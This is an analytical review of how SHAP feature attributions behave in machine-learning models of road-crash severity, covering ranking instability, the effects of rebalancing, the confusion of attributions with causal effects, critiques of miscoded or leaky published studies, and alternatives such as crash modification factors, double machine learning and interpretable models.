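SHAP attributions can change with how the analyst codes the data. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested this on census records of 46,144 people in Virginia. They trained XGBoost to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000, then grouped ages into bands, retrained the model and compared the explanations. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features by importance. Where it had ranked first, it often dropped by three to five places. Merging racial categories, such as White and Black, could reduce the importance of race almost to zero.

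The same thing can happen with drivers' ages. Suppose that being over 75 adds 1.0 to the log-odds of a severe crash, age otherwise has no effect, and 5 percent of drivers are over 75. An 80-year-old driver then gets a SHAP value of 0.95. If the analyst groups everyone over 60 into one band, which covers 20 percent of drivers, the retrained model will add about 0.25 to the log-odds for the whole band, and the 80-year-old's SHAP value will drop to 0.20. The mean absolute SHAP value hardly changes, from 0.095 to 0.080, so a bar chart of these means would not reveal the problem.

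SHAP describes both models correctly in this example. The second model treats an 80-year-old like a 61-year-old, and the low value for age reflects the banding rather than anything about older drivers.

In a second experiment, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the ages they passed to the explainer. By searching for suitable age-band boundaries, they lowered age's rank, while at least 88 percent of the explanations still added up to the model's original decision. They were concerned about companies hiding discrimination from an auditor. In road safety, a paper should list its bands and merged categories, because a reader cannot interpret the rank of age or weather without them.

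### Rankings after retraining

In the example region, equally accurate models could rank either the speed limit or the rural setting first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features overlap strongly, no method can produce a ranking that is at once faithful to the model, stable when the analyst retrains, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. The computer-checked proof takes four lines. If two equally good models rank a pair in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking contradicts one of the models unless it declares a tie, and then it isn't complete.

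For features interchangeable in the data, the importance ranking flips up to half of the time. Features that overlap but have clearly different effects should flip less often. In gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree happens to pick keeps an advantage, because later trees fit only what it left unexplained. Under simplifying assumptions, Caraker and colleagues calculate that this feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.8, that is almost three times as much. In random forests, the credit evens out as the number of trees grows.

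Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the mean absolute SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the gap between two features is small compared with how much it varies. For hour and light condition, or Ohio's three age variables, a tie would often be the most accurate result.

A predictor's importance ranking can differ greatly between members of the same ensemble. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compares the members of an ensemble trained on heart-disease data. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure, which are closely related, ranked as the two most important predictors in one member and at the bottom in some others.

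Sampling methods such as KernelSHAP also add noise to the attributions. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tested neural network classifiers on five datasets and, in more than a quarter of cases, could not confirm the top-ranked feature at the 5 percent level. Sampling noise does not affect TreeSHAP.

The closest test in transport is Balfaqih and Arief's (2026) *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. They used 47 features of 5,964 medical supply shipments to predict whether each went by air or by land and sea. They trained a logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and a gradient boosting model. For each model, they computed SHAP rankings on 20 random splits of the data, which gives 190 pairs of rankings to compare.

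They used two measures. Rank correlation compares the order of all 47 features, and a value of 1 means the order is identical. Top-five overlap is the number of features that appear in both top fives, divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67, and two that share three score 3/7, or 0.43.

| Comparison | Rank correlation, all features | Top-five overlap |
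|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, retrained | 0.917 | not quoted |
| Tree ensembles, retrained | 0.76–0.79 | 0.80 (boosting), 0.76 (forest) |
| Least stable neural network, retrained | not quoted | 0.38 |
| Different models, averaged over retraining | 0.83–0.98 | 0.44 on average, from 0.11 to 1.00 |

The tree ensembles had the lower correlations because dozens of features with almost no effect swapped places at the bottom of the list. They were the most stable at the top, which is the part that matters. Different models agreed with each other much less. On average, two models shared about three of their top five features, and the least similar pair shared only one, although the models' mean accuracies differed by less than four percentage points.

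These differences seem to come from the models rather than from faulty explanations. In a deletion test, removing the top five SHAP features changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for random features. Balfaqih and Arief advise companies to act on features that rank at the top in every model and to treat the others as hypotheses.

They also found the problem with Models A and B in practice. For most of their models, SHAP gave the quantity of one shipment a positive value while LIME gave it a negative coefficient. Both can be right, because SHAP compares the quantity with the background data and LIME measures the slope near the shipment.

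No crash-severity study appears to have published the same test. Castellani and colleagues came closest by keeping only features that their software selected in at least three of four samples. That procedure tests whether a feature is selected consistently, but not whether its SHAP rank is stable. The automated-vehicle study that retrained its model without artificial crashes made only one comparison. Rankings for severe crashes may well be less stable than those for freight, since the smaller class made up 24 percent of the freight records but only 1.27 percent of the Ohio records. With TreeSHAP, the test takes little computation, most of it for training the model 20 times.

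### Explaining a rebalanced model

Analysts who correct for class imbalance before training change the model they are explaining. Suppose 23.3 percent of the crashes in a dataset are severe, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.19. If the analyst duplicates severe crashes until they make up half of the data, the log-odds become 0. A logistic regression that fits well keeps about the same coefficients, but its constant rises by 1.19. If the background crashes stay the same, the baseline and every prediction rise by 1.19, and the SHAP values on the log-odds scale don't change.

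Rebalancing changes the predicted probabilities, as class weighting does, and the size of each effect in percentage points. A factor that adds 0.5 to the log-odds raises the risk from 23.3 to 33.4 percent in the original model, but from 50 to 62.2 percent in the rebalanced one. The distortion would be much larger in Ohio, where the same factor adds 0.8 percentage points at the natural rate and 12.2 after rebalancing.

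SHAP values on the log-odds scale also change if the analyst takes the background from the rebalanced data. If 25 percent of drivers in severe crashes were unbelted, compared with 5 percent in other crashes, increasing the proportion of severe crashes would raise the share of unbelted drivers in the background.

| | Natural background | Rebalanced background |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unbelted drivers | 9.7% | 15% |
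| SHAP value, unbelted driver | 1.67 | 1.57 |
| SHAP value, belted driver | −0.18 | −0.28 |

The coefficient is 1.85 in both columns. The second column compares each driver with a mixture of crashes that no police force has recorded, and the baseline shifts by 1.29 instead of 1.19.

*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) nevertheless recommends balancing the background, because imbalanced data can produce stray dots in a summary plot. Another reason to consider balancing is that a random background of 100 Ohio crashes would contain about one severe crash, so the baseline would depend heavily on chance. But a larger background with the natural class proportions would solve this problem without changing what the SHAP values mean.

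Rebalancing can change tree ensembles more than regressions, because it also affects which splits the trees choose. There is little evidence on how much. Liu trained gradient boosting on a credit dataset with and without SMOTE, and the two SHAP rankings had a rank correlation of 0.96. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports an index of explanation stability for two business datasets. On one, SMOTE left a random forest's index almost unchanged (0.961 before, 0.962 after). On the other, where 16.1 percent of cases were in the rare class, the index fell from 0.943 to 0.770, even though the forest got better at finding the rare cases.

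Three datasets, none of them about crashes, cannot settle the question. An analyst who needs to rebalance can train the model with and without rebalancing and publish both feature rankings. If the rankings agree, the analyst can subtract 1.19 from the rebalanced model's log-odds before converting them to probabilities. This correction is exact only if rebalancing changed nothing but the model's constant.

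## Why an attribution is not the effect of a safety measure

SHAP values can describe a model correctly and stay the same after retraining, yet still mislead a road authority. They explain the difference between the model's prediction for one crash and its average prediction. An authority deciding whether to enforce belt use needs to know how many people would be badly hurt with and without enforcement, on the same roads and with the same drivers.

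The two comparisons can give very different results, as in a hypothetical set of 1,000 crashes. Half of the drivers are aggressive and half are careful, but the police do not record temperament.

| Drivers | Belted: crashes | Belted: severe | Unbelted: crashes | Unbelted: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 200 | 40 (20%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| Careful | 450 | 18 (4%) | 50 | 3 (6%) |
| All | 650 | 58 (8.9%) | 350 | 93 (26.6%) |

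A seat belt cuts the risk of a severe outcome by a third among both aggressive drivers and other drivers. In the pooled records it appears to cut the risk by two thirds, from 26.6 to 8.9 percent, because 300 of the 350 unbelted drivers are aggressive and aggressive drivers have worse crashes.

A model trained on these records without temperament would learn the pooled figures. Its average prediction would be 15.1 percent, so SHAP would give a missing belt +11.5 percentage points and a worn belt −6.2. This attribution is correct, because the predictions match the frequencies in the records and the only feature gets all the credit. But the model would predict 62 fewer severe crashes if all 350 unbelted drivers had worn belts. The real reduction would be 31, with 30 among the aggressive drivers and one among the careful ones.

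Recording temperament would correct the model, but its SHAP values would still differ from the effect of wearing a belt. For an aggressive, unbelted driver, interventional SHAP would give the missing belt 4.7 points and temperament 10.2. Conditional SHAP would give the belt 7.7 points, because a missing belt is also a sign of an aggressive driver. A belt would actually lower this driver's risk by 10 points, from 30 to 20 percent. An analyst can get that figure from the corrected model by changing the belt input and comparing the two predictions.

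### Choices that drivers and engineers make

Belt use in this example is endogenous because temperament, which is not recorded, influences both belt use and the outcome. Mannering and colleagues also use belts as an example, and they expect the problem to be most serious where a factor reflects somebody's choice. Drivers choose whether to buckle up and whether to set out in a storm. Engineers tend to choose dangerous places for signals and street lights. Suppose that 15 percent of crashes on a dark bend are severe, that lighting lowers this to 12 percent, and that the figure is 8 percent on the ordinary unlit roads nearby. If the data do not identify the bend, lighting will have a positive SHAP value, even though it made crashes on the bend less severe.

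Selection also affects which drivers appear in the records. Mannering and colleagues describe a mountain pass where cautious drivers stay at home or travel another way when snow is heavy. Suppose 5 percent of cautious drivers' crashes and 15 percent of reckless drivers' crashes are severe, whatever the weather. If reckless drivers account for 20 percent of crashes on clear days and 50 percent in snow, the severe share is 7 percent on clear days and 10 percent in snow. A model would attribute the three-point increase to snow, although it comes entirely from the change in drivers.

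The mix of drivers can also change after the analyst trains the model. Mannering and colleagues suggest that advanced safety features may make people more confident about driving in bad weather. If that brought the cautious drivers back to the pass, the severe share in snow would fall to 7 percent, and the model's predictions would be wrong as well as its explanation.

The size and direction of such biases are hard to know in advance. Safe drivers may avoid dangerous roads, which would make those roads look worse in crash records, but Mannering and colleagues know of no study that has measured this. They also point out that people who crash often may have mostly minor crashes, and that even the safest drivers sometimes crash, so a sample may include the full range of drivers.

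Under-reporting is another form of selection, because police hear about a smaller share of minor crashes than of severe ones. Suppose a motorway and a network of country lanes each have 1,000 crashes a year, 50 of them severe. Police learn of every severe crash, but of only 90 percent of the others on the motorway and 30 percent on the lanes. Then 5.5 percent of recorded motorway crashes and 14.9 percent of recorded lane crashes will be severe. A classifier trained on these records would predict that a lane crash is nearly three times as likely to be severe as a motorway crash, although the true shares are equal.

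Mannering and colleagues conclude that analysts often have to trade off predicting crashes well against understanding their causes. Neural networks and tree ensembles predict well and can handle very large datasets, but they reveal little about causes. The causal methods that economists favour are better at isolating an effect, but they usually use aggregated data and few variables, so they predict individual crashes poorly. Regressions that allow for endogeneity or unobserved heterogeneity should be better than ordinary regressions at both prediction and causal understanding, but they need detailed data and heavy computation.

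Mannering and colleagues do not think that analysts should give up on prediction. Some supporters of causal methods argue that no prediction is better than one from a flawed causal model. Their reply is that these critics rarely offer evidence for this and overlook the benefits of prediction. The belt example supports Mannering and colleagues, because a control room deciding which crash needs an ambulance first can use the 26.6 percent as it stands. Unbelted drivers in those records do have that risk. The figure is wrong only when someone uses it to forecast what would happen if those drivers wore belts.

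Misreported belt use can widen the gap further, because drivers who escape serious injury can falsely tell an officer that they were wearing a belt. If a fifth of the unbelted drivers without severe injuries did so in the invented crashes, the apparent cut in risk would grow from 66 to 73 percent. The British police form, *Accident Statistics* (2011), has separate codes for independently confirmed and unconfirmed belt use, so an analyst with access to this field can check whether the result depends on unconfirmed claims.

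### A police code read backwards

A study of British crashes shows how an attribution can turn into a claim about a safety measure. In *Improving road safety*, Le (2025) trained LightGBM on 106,004 crashes from 2022 to predict whether each was fatal, serious or slight. SHAP ranked police attendance first, ahead of the number of vehicles and the speed limit. Le interpreted the plot as showing milder outcomes where an officer attended, suggested that police presence may reduce severity, and listed better enforcement strategies among the policy lessons. However, the model labelled only 109 of the 5,004 fatal or serious crashes in the test set as either fatal or serious.

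Police attendance is a post-crash variable. An officer who arrives quickly might save a life by giving first aid, but the severity of a crash also affects whether an officer comes. In a survey for the Department for Transport's *STATS19 collection and use* (2025), the organisations that supply the data reported that forces are considerably less likely to attend collisions that control room staff perceive as slight. Attended crashes should therefore be worse on average, the opposite of Le's result.

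The codes explain the contradiction. Le's table of variables lists 1 as "No" and 2 as "Yes". On the official form, 1 means "Yes" and 2 means "No" for whether an officer attended the scene and obtained the details for the report. Northern Ireland's guide to its crash data, OpenDataNI's *Data guide 2022*, uses the same order as the form. Le's codes for light, weather and junction type match the form, so Le is unlikely to have deliberately recoded attendance alone.

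The paper's summary statistics also support the official codes. The attendance column has a mean of 1.481, a standard deviation of 0.766 and codes from 1 to 3. These figures fit only one mix of the three codes, with about 69 percent of crashes coded 1, 14 percent coded 2 and 17 percent coded 3. The third code, which the table of variables omits, probably marks crashes reported by members of the public. Police attended about 69 percent of the recorded crashes under the official codes, but only about 14 percent under Le's codes, which seems implausibly low.

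With the codes the right way round, the SHAP plot links police attendance to more severe crashes, as we would expect if control rooms send officers to the crashes that sound worst. The plot does not support the idea that police presence makes crashes milder.

Le (2026), in *Safety-oriented and explainable machine learning for KSI crash risk prediction*, is much more careful about causes. The study covers 503,475 crashes from 2020 to 2024 and predicts whether each was a KSI crash, with a moderate ROC-AUC of 0.664. Le states that SHAP values do not imply causality and that the attendance pattern may result from reporting practices. But Le lists the same reversed codes, and so reports higher predicted severity for crashes without recorded attendance. According to the Department for Transport's *STATS20 2024 specification* (2024), authorities could keep using the 2011 codes until 1 January 2025,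 so the 2011 codes should apply to most of the data.

Calling a pattern an association does not help if its direction is wrong. A table of the share of KSI crashes for each attendance code would have exposed the problem by showing that the crashes police supposedly did not attend were the more severe ones. Le removed other post-crash variables, such as the number of casualties, and removing attendance as well would have avoided the problem.

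### Dry roads and bad weather

The 2026 study also found higher predicted severity on good road surfaces and lower predicted severity in bad weather. Le explains both results by risk compensation, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived risk at an acceptable level. On this theory, drivers slow down in rain and speed up when conditions feel safe, so crashes on dry roads happen at higher speeds. Like the similar explanation for poor pavement in Iran, this is plausible but untested. Le could not test it because the crash records contain speed limits but not vehicle speeds.

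A change in who is on the road could produce the same pattern. Mannering and colleagues mention motorcyclists as particularly likely to stay off the road in rain and snow. Le's 30 inputs describe the road, the surroundings, the time and the number of vehicles, but not whether any was a motorcycle. Suppose 45 percent of motorcycle crashes and 18 percent of other crashes are severe, whatever the surface. If motorcycles are involved in a fifth of crashes on dry roads and a tenth on wet ones, 23.4 percent of dry-road crashes and 20.7 percent of wet-road crashes will be severe, and the model will attribute the difference to the surface.

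The weather codes are another reason for doubt. Le's table presents higher codes as worse weather, but code 4 on the police form means fine weather with high winds, and codes 8 and 9 mean "Other" and "Unknown". Weather codes went up to 9 in the 2022 data. If the later study kept the highest codes, the reddest dots in its SHAP plot would include crashes in unknown weather. Officers probably did not attend many of those crashes, so most would be slight. An analyst could settle this by removing codes 8 and 9 and recalculating the SHAP values.

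Even if wet conditions did make crashes less severe, that would not make wet roads safer. Suppose a road has 10 crashes per 1,000 dry hours, 2.3 of them severe, and 20 crashes per 1,000 wet hours, 3.6 of them severe. The severe share is lower in the wet, at 18 percent against 23, but severe crashes are over 50 percent more frequent. Le acknowledges that bad conditions may increase the number of crashes. A severity classifier cannot account for that increase, so an authority would be mistaken to cancel drainage work because wet roads had negative SHAP values.

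### Longitude as a risk factor

Some features predict severity only because they are correlated with a cause missing from the data. Theodoraki, Koliou and Yannis (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Municipal Road Safety*, trained XGBoost on 119 records from the Athens area for 2016 to 2020. The paper describes these as crash records, but they appear to be municipality-level summaries. Longitude had the highest mean absolute SHAP value, 0.0353, and predicted severity was highest in western municipalities.

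An authority cannot reduce injuries by changing a town's longitude, which must stand for something else about the west, perhaps faster roads or more lorries. The study had no data on traffic volume, land use or population density, and Theodoraki and colleagues say that including them might change the spatial pattern. Until those data are included, the ranking shows where severity is high but not why.

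The next three features were the average numbers of deaths, crashes and slight injuries. Deaths and slight injuries are part of what the model predicts, so their high ranks do not identify causes either. The risk index built from the model gives equal weight to predicted severity, the SHAP contribution of location, and the recorded share of KSI crashes. Predicted severity already includes the contribution of location, so the index counts location twice, and a western municipality gets a worse score partly because it is in the west.

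Le's 2026 model also includes latitude and longitude, which Le kept to let it learn regional patterns. In Britain, coordinates also reveal which police force recorded the crash. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualty statistics background quality report* explains that forces may use whatever forms and technology they choose. Some of the regional variation in predicted severity may therefore come from differences in how forces record injuries.

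### What a crash modification factor measures

Engineers already express the effect of a road-safety measure as a crash modification factor, the ratio by which they expect the measure to multiply the number of crashes. If a junction would otherwise have 10 crashes a year and a new layout has a factor of 0.8, the engineer expects eight. Researchers develop these factors from historical crash data so that safety professionals can estimate a measure's effect (Porter, 2023, *Estimating effectiveness of safety treatments in the absence of crash data*).

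| | SHAP value from a severity classifier | Crash modification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One crash's prediction with the average prediction | Crashes with the measure and crashes without it |
| Subject | Any recorded feature, including age or longitude | A measure that someone can carry out |
| Unit | Log-odds or percentage points | Ratio of crash numbers |
| Includes changes in how many crashes happen | No | Yes |
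| Depends on the background crashes | Yes | No |

The CMF Clearinghouse (2025), a public US database of crash modification factors, accepts studies that use crash data, aim to quantify the safety effect of a road feature, concern something engineers are responsible for, and state explicit values for the factor. A SHAP ranking would not meet the last criterion. None of the criteria requires a particular study design, so an engineer still has to check how a listed study separated the measure's effect from other influences.

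A roadside barrier shows why severity alone is not enough. Suppose a bend has 10 crashes a year, four of them severe. After engineers install a barrier, the bend has 14 crashes a year, because some drivers who would have recovered on the verge now hit the barrier, but only 1.4 of them are severe. The factors are related as follows:

factor for severe crashes = factor for all crashes × (severe share with the measure / severe share without it)

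Here that is 1.4 × (10% / 40%) = 0.35. A severity classifier can at best give the ratio in brackets, 0.25, which exaggerates the benefit.

### Turning SHAP values into factors

Some researchers have proposed deriving crash modification factors from SHAP values, but the severity classifiers described so far are unsuitable for this. In the barrier example, the difference in log-odds between a 40 and a 10 percent risk is −1.79. Its exponential is an odds ratio of 0.17, which is neither the severity ratio of 0.25 nor the crash modification factor of 0.35.

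A model that predicts the number of crashes on each road is a better starting point. If its raw output is the logarithm of the expected number, a difference between two SHAP values converts into a ratio of crash numbers:

factor = exp(SHAP value with the measure − SHAP value without it)

Suppose a road authority wants to widen shoulders from four feet to six. If the model has no interactions, the baseline cancels out and the formula gives the ratio of predicted crashes on otherwise identical roads. With interactions, the ratio varies with the road and the background data, so no single factor applies to every site.

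The conversion is arithmetically correct, but the result can still be far from the effect of widening a shoulder. Suppose that curvy roads have five crashes a year and straight roads have two, and that a wide shoulder prevents 10 percent of crashes. Eighty percent of the narrow-shouldered roads are curvy, but only 20 percent of the wide-shouldered roads are, because engineers built the wide-shouldered roads to a newer standard.

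| | Four-foot shoulder | Six-foot shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Average crashes a year | 4.4 | 2.34 |
| SHAP value, if half the roads have each width and the model lacks curvature | +0.32 | −0.32 |

The formula gives a factor of 0.53, so the authority would expect widening to prevent 47 percent of crashes instead of 10. If the model included curvature and fitted it correctly, the formula would give 0.90. An ordinary regression with the same variables would give the same answers, so the proposal amounts to comparing different roads at one time. A flexible model may capture the shape of the relationship better, for instance if extra width stops helping beyond eight feet, but it does not correct for missing variables.

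### Comparing the same sites before and after

A before–after study counts crashes at the same sites before and after engineers install a measure. Because each site is compared with itself, features that stay the same, such as curves, do not distort the result.

The main danger is that authorities often choose sites that have just had a bad year, when the next year would usually have been better anyway. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data to Enhance Safety Analysis* (2025), a National Academies guide for American transport agencies, lists this effect, known as regression to the mean, among the weaknesses of relying on crash history. Suppose a junction had 10 crashes last year, while similar junctions average five. Engineers install a signal, and the junction then averages 5.4 crashes a year. The simple ratio of crashes after to crashes before is 0.54, but part of the fall would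 have happened without the signal.

The usual correction, the empirical Bayes method, estimates how many crashes the site would have had by combining its own record with the average for similar sites. The average gets more weight when the comparison sites are more alike. If the average is 5 with a weight of 0.8, and the site's own record is 10 with a weight of 0.2, the estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. The factor is then 5.4/6 = 0.9. Analysts also need untreated sites to account for general changes, such as the fall in traffic during the pandemic.

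Machine learning can help estimate a safety measure's effect by predicting how many crashes a site would have had without the measure. Zayandehroodi et al. (2025), in *Evaluating Safety Countermeasures at Highway-Railway Grade Crossings*, review before–after methods and argue that adding machine learning gives more reliable and precise estimates while allowing effects to differ between road segments. This use of a black-box model is easier to defend than reading its attributions as effects, because the analyst needs only its predictions.

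### Estimating an effect from crash records

Before–after studies work less well for belts, because a driver rarely has two comparable crashes, one with a belt and one without. Mannering and colleagues describe joint models for such cases. These fit two equations together:

inclination to wear a belt = effects of recorded factors + u
inclination to severe injury = effects of recorded factors + c × belt + v

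Here u and v stand for everything the police did not record, and c is the effect of the belt. Aggressive drivers would tend to have a low u and a high v. An ordinary severity model assumes that u and v are unrelated, so its estimate of c includes the difference in temperament. A joint model estimates the correlation between u and v along with c, which brings the estimate of c closer to the effect of the belt.

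The weak point is that nobody observes u or v, so the analyst has to assume how they vary together. Copulas, which are formulas for linking two distributions, let the analyst try several shapes and keep the one that fits best. A variable that affects severity only through belt use also helps. A local campaign of belt checks might qualify if it did not also make people drive more slowly.

Other methods use machine learning to adjust for recorded factors. **Double machine learning** trains one model to predict severity from everything except belt use, and another to predict belt use from the same features. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value, then regresses the severity residuals on the belt-use residuals. The analyst trains the models on one part of the data and does the subtraction on another to avoid fitting noise.

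If the records of the 1,000 invented crashes included temperament, the severity model would predict a risk of 26 percent for aggressive drivers and 4.2 percent for careful ones. The belt model would predict belt use of 40 percent and 90 percent, respectively. The final regression would estimate that a belt lowers the risk by 7.8 percentage points. This is a weighted average of the 10-point effect for aggressive drivers and the 2-point effect for careful ones, and it is closer to the effect for aggressive drivers because their belt use varies more.

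A **causal forest** estimates how an effect differs between groups. Its splits separate crashes in which the seat belt makes a large difference from those in which it makes a small one, whereas an ordinary random forest's splits separate severe crashes from others. A causal forest usually uses one half of each tree's data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects, so that a group does not stand out merely by chance.

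| Method | Temperament in the data | Estimated cut in risk from a belt |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between SHAP values | No | 17.6 points |
| Double machine learning | No | 17.6 points |
| Double machine learning | Yes | 7.8 points |
| Causal forest | Yes | 10 points if aggressive, 2 if careful |

The true average effect of belts over all 1,000 drivers is a 6-point reduction, since 18 percent would have had severe crashes without belts and 12 percent with them. An analyst can estimate it by averaging the causal forest's estimates over all drivers. If the data omit temperament, double machine learning gives the same wrong answer as SHAP, because it can adjust only for factors the police recorded. Its advantage is that the analyst has to name one measure, decide which factors to adjust for, and report an estimate with a standard error. Other researchers can then challenge the list of factors, which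 is harder to do with a ranking of 30 features.

### The American guide's advice

Mannering and Shankar helped write the National Academies guide, which gives the researchers' advice and is not an official standard. It advises agencies to start with the question they want to answer, and says that traditional methods may be enough. Its main example is the *Highway Safety Manual*, the standard American handbook, whose method predicts the number of crashes at a site from traffic volume and road features. The guide marks AI as not applicable to the crash history that this method uses, but recommends it for building the inventories of streetlights, signs and lane markings that the method also needs.

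When an agency uses someone else's model, the guide advises understanding the model's limits, examining the cases where it fails as well as its overall scores, and expecting that models trained in one setting may not transfer to another. The guide is less cautious when it lists "proactive countermeasure for preventing accidents" among the advantages of AI. A good forecast of where crashes will happen can show an agency where to look, but it does not identify the measure that would prevent them.

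One of the guide's pilot projects shows how AI can help with causal questions indirectly. Oregon had an inventory of the streetlights on its state highways around Portland, but none for the rest of the state. The National Academies team trained a model to find the lights in roadside images and tested it on 70 miles of highway around Portland. At least 98 percent of the lights it reported were real, and it found at least 90 percent of those that existed. It sometimes made mistakes with rare lamp shapes and scenes such as steel bridges. An agency that knows where its lights are and when they were installed could compare crashes before and after each installation.

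## How much accuracy opaque models add, and models that can be read directly

Analysts need SHAP only because they chose a model they cannot read, and that choice is easiest to defend if the model predicts much better than a regression fitted to the same crashes. Three recent studies each trained both kinds of model on the same records and scored them on the same held-out crashes. The table compares the ROC-AUC of the readable model and the best opaque model in each study.

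| Study and outcome | Readable model | Opaque model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 503,475 crashes: severe or slight | Logistic regression, 0.636 | LightGBM, 0.664 | 0.028 |
| Iran, 19,956 crashes: injury or damage only | Logistic regression, 0.638 | Random forest, 0.701 | 0.063 |
| Florida, 12,563 pedestrian and cyclist crashes: three grades | Logistic regression, 0.658 | Neural network, 0.663 | 0.005 |
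| Florida, same crashes: severe or not | Linear support vector machine, 0.771 | Neural network, 0.779 | 0.008 |

A linear support vector machine gives each feature one weight and adds them up, so an analyst can read it much like a regression.

The British figures come from Le's 2026 study. Out of 1,000 pairs of one severe and one slight crash, LightGBM would put 664 in the right order and the regression 636. When Le replaced SMOTE with class weighting, LightGBM's ROC-AUC rose from 0.664 to 0.692, so the choice of rebalancing method mattered as much as the choice of model. At Le's common threshold of 0.35, the regression finds 81 percent of the severe crashes and LightGBM 61 percent, but the regression also flags about two thirds of all crashes and LightGBM about 43 percent, which makes this comparison less informative.

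The gap in the Iranian study by Azhdari and colleagues is the widest, but it may be overstated. Their model is a mixed-effects random forest, which adds a correction for each road to an ordinary forest. The 0.701 is its score with the corrections switched off, but the forest still had three columns that are constant along a road: traffic volume, access points per kilometre and the share of heavy vehicles. With only 100 roads, these values nearly identify the road, and the test crashes happened on roads the forest could have seen in training. Traffic volume also had the largest mean absolute SHAP value. A forest can learn a separate risk for each traffic figure, whereas the regression has to fit one slope through all of them. Azhdari and colleagues say a fair test for new roads would hold out entire roads.

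In a Florida study, Anowar concludes that tree ensembles match or exceed deep learning. This is true for macro-F1, the F1 score averaged equally over the classes. On three severity grades, a random forest scored 0.487 and the deeper neural network 0.457. By ROC-AUC, the network scored slightly higher than the forest on both tasks. For the three grades, logistic regression beat the network on macro-F1 and the forest on ROC-AUC, so neither kind of opaque model had a clear advantage.

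Other comparisons are mixed. Ridge regression beat a random forest in three of Castellani and colleagues' four Ohio samples. In Zhu and colleagues' New York study, XGBoost's accuracy was five points higher than logistic regression's. In *From Prediction to Prevention*, a study of bus accidents, XGBoost had a higher ROC-AUC than logistic regression and five other models.

Small gaps in accuracy make sense for this kind of data. Most fields on a police form are categories, and a regression with a column for each category can give each one its own effect. A flexible model can gain only from interactions and from curved relationships between severity and the few numerical fields, and there are often too few severe crashes for it to learn many interactions. Neither kind of model can use the impact speed or the victim's frailty if nobody recorded them.

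### Weak models with tidy plots

Le's SHAP plot looks as orderly as one from a highly accurate model would. SHAP explains the model's prediction, so its calculation does not use the crash's actual outcome. An analyst could shuffle the severity labels, train a tree ensemble on the shuffled data and still get a complete ranking of features, with shares that add up exactly.

The British model's probabilities are weak, as measured by the Brier score, where lower is better. Predicting the average risk of 23.3 percent for every crash would score 0.233 × 0.767 = 0.179. All four models did worse, from 0.190 for LightGBM and 0.192 for XGBoost to 0.227 for logistic regression. Le considers 0.190 good because it is below 0.20, but a useful benchmark has to depend on how common severe crashes are.

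Le's threshold table shows that, among crashes to which LightGBM gave a probability of at least 50 percent, only 36.6 percent were severe. This contradicts the paper's statement that a predicted probability of 0.6 means a risk of about 60 percent. The likely cause is SMOTE, which made half of the training crashes severe. The model still orders crashes better than chance, and recalibration would probably bring its Brier score below 0.179. Until the model is recalibrated, an authority should not use its probabilities as risks, and SHAP values in percentage points have the same distortion.

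Anowar makes a similar mistake, giving the Brier score of a naive forecast for severe Florida crashes as about 0.165, which is the share of crashes that were severe. The correct score is 0.165 × 0.835 = 0.138. The random forest's 0.130 is therefore only a slight improvement, while the linear support vector machine scored 0.101 and the neural network 0.099.

### An accuracy of 84.9 percent

Some papers report much higher scores. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Driver Injury Prediction and Factor Analysis in Passenger Vehicle-to-Passenger Vehicle Collision Accidents*, trained XGBoost on data from 182,296 American drivers and reported 84.9 percent accuracy over four injury grades. They first balanced the grades by copying drivers from rare grades and discarding some from common ones. Each copy kept the driver's categorical values, but they changed its numeric values by up to 5 or 10 percent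 (the paper gives both figures).

| Driver's injury | Share of drivers before balancing | Recall before balancing | Recall after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| Possible or minor | 26.9% | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Serious | 8.8% | 21.0% | 85.9% |
| Fatal | 19.0% | 88.1% | 89.6% |

The reported accuracies imply that the test data were balanced too. Accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by each grade's share of the test set. For the study's LightGBM model, a plain average of the four recalls gives 79.2 percent, while weighting them by the original shares gives 81.2 percent. The paper reports 79.15 percent, so the four grades must have been equally common in the test set. The decision tree's results support the same conclusion, since its reported accuracy is 71.3 percent and the original shares would give 74.0 percent.

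To make seriously injured drivers a quarter of the data, the researchers had to expand about 16,000 records to about 45,600 by adding near-identical copies. If they did this before splitting off the test set, roughly 80 percent of the serious cases in the test set would have had a near-identical copy in the training set. The model could then match drivers to their copies instead of predicting their injuries.

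The paper does not give the order of the two steps, and the researchers could have balanced each part separately. But the results look like leakage. Recall quadrupled for the grade that needed heavy copying and hardly changed for the others. If balancing had only made the model more likely to predict serious injuries, the model should have mislabelled more minor and fatal cases.

The 79.5 percent accuracy before balancing is not typical of police data either. The researchers added a database of fatal crashes to a sample of all police-reported crashes, which raised the share of drivers who died from 0.4 to 19 percent. Their inputs also include two post-crash variables, airbag deployment and the number of damaged areas on the car. By contrast, Le applied SMOTE only to the training data and left the test set in its natural proportions, which is one reason the British scores look modest.

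### Rudin's argument and the replies

If a regression's accuracy is within a few hundredths of an opaque model's, an analyst could use the regression. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead.

Rudin disputes that a readable model must be less accurate. When the features are meaningful and well prepared, simple and complex models often perform about equally. The Rashomon effect supports this, because if many different models predict equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

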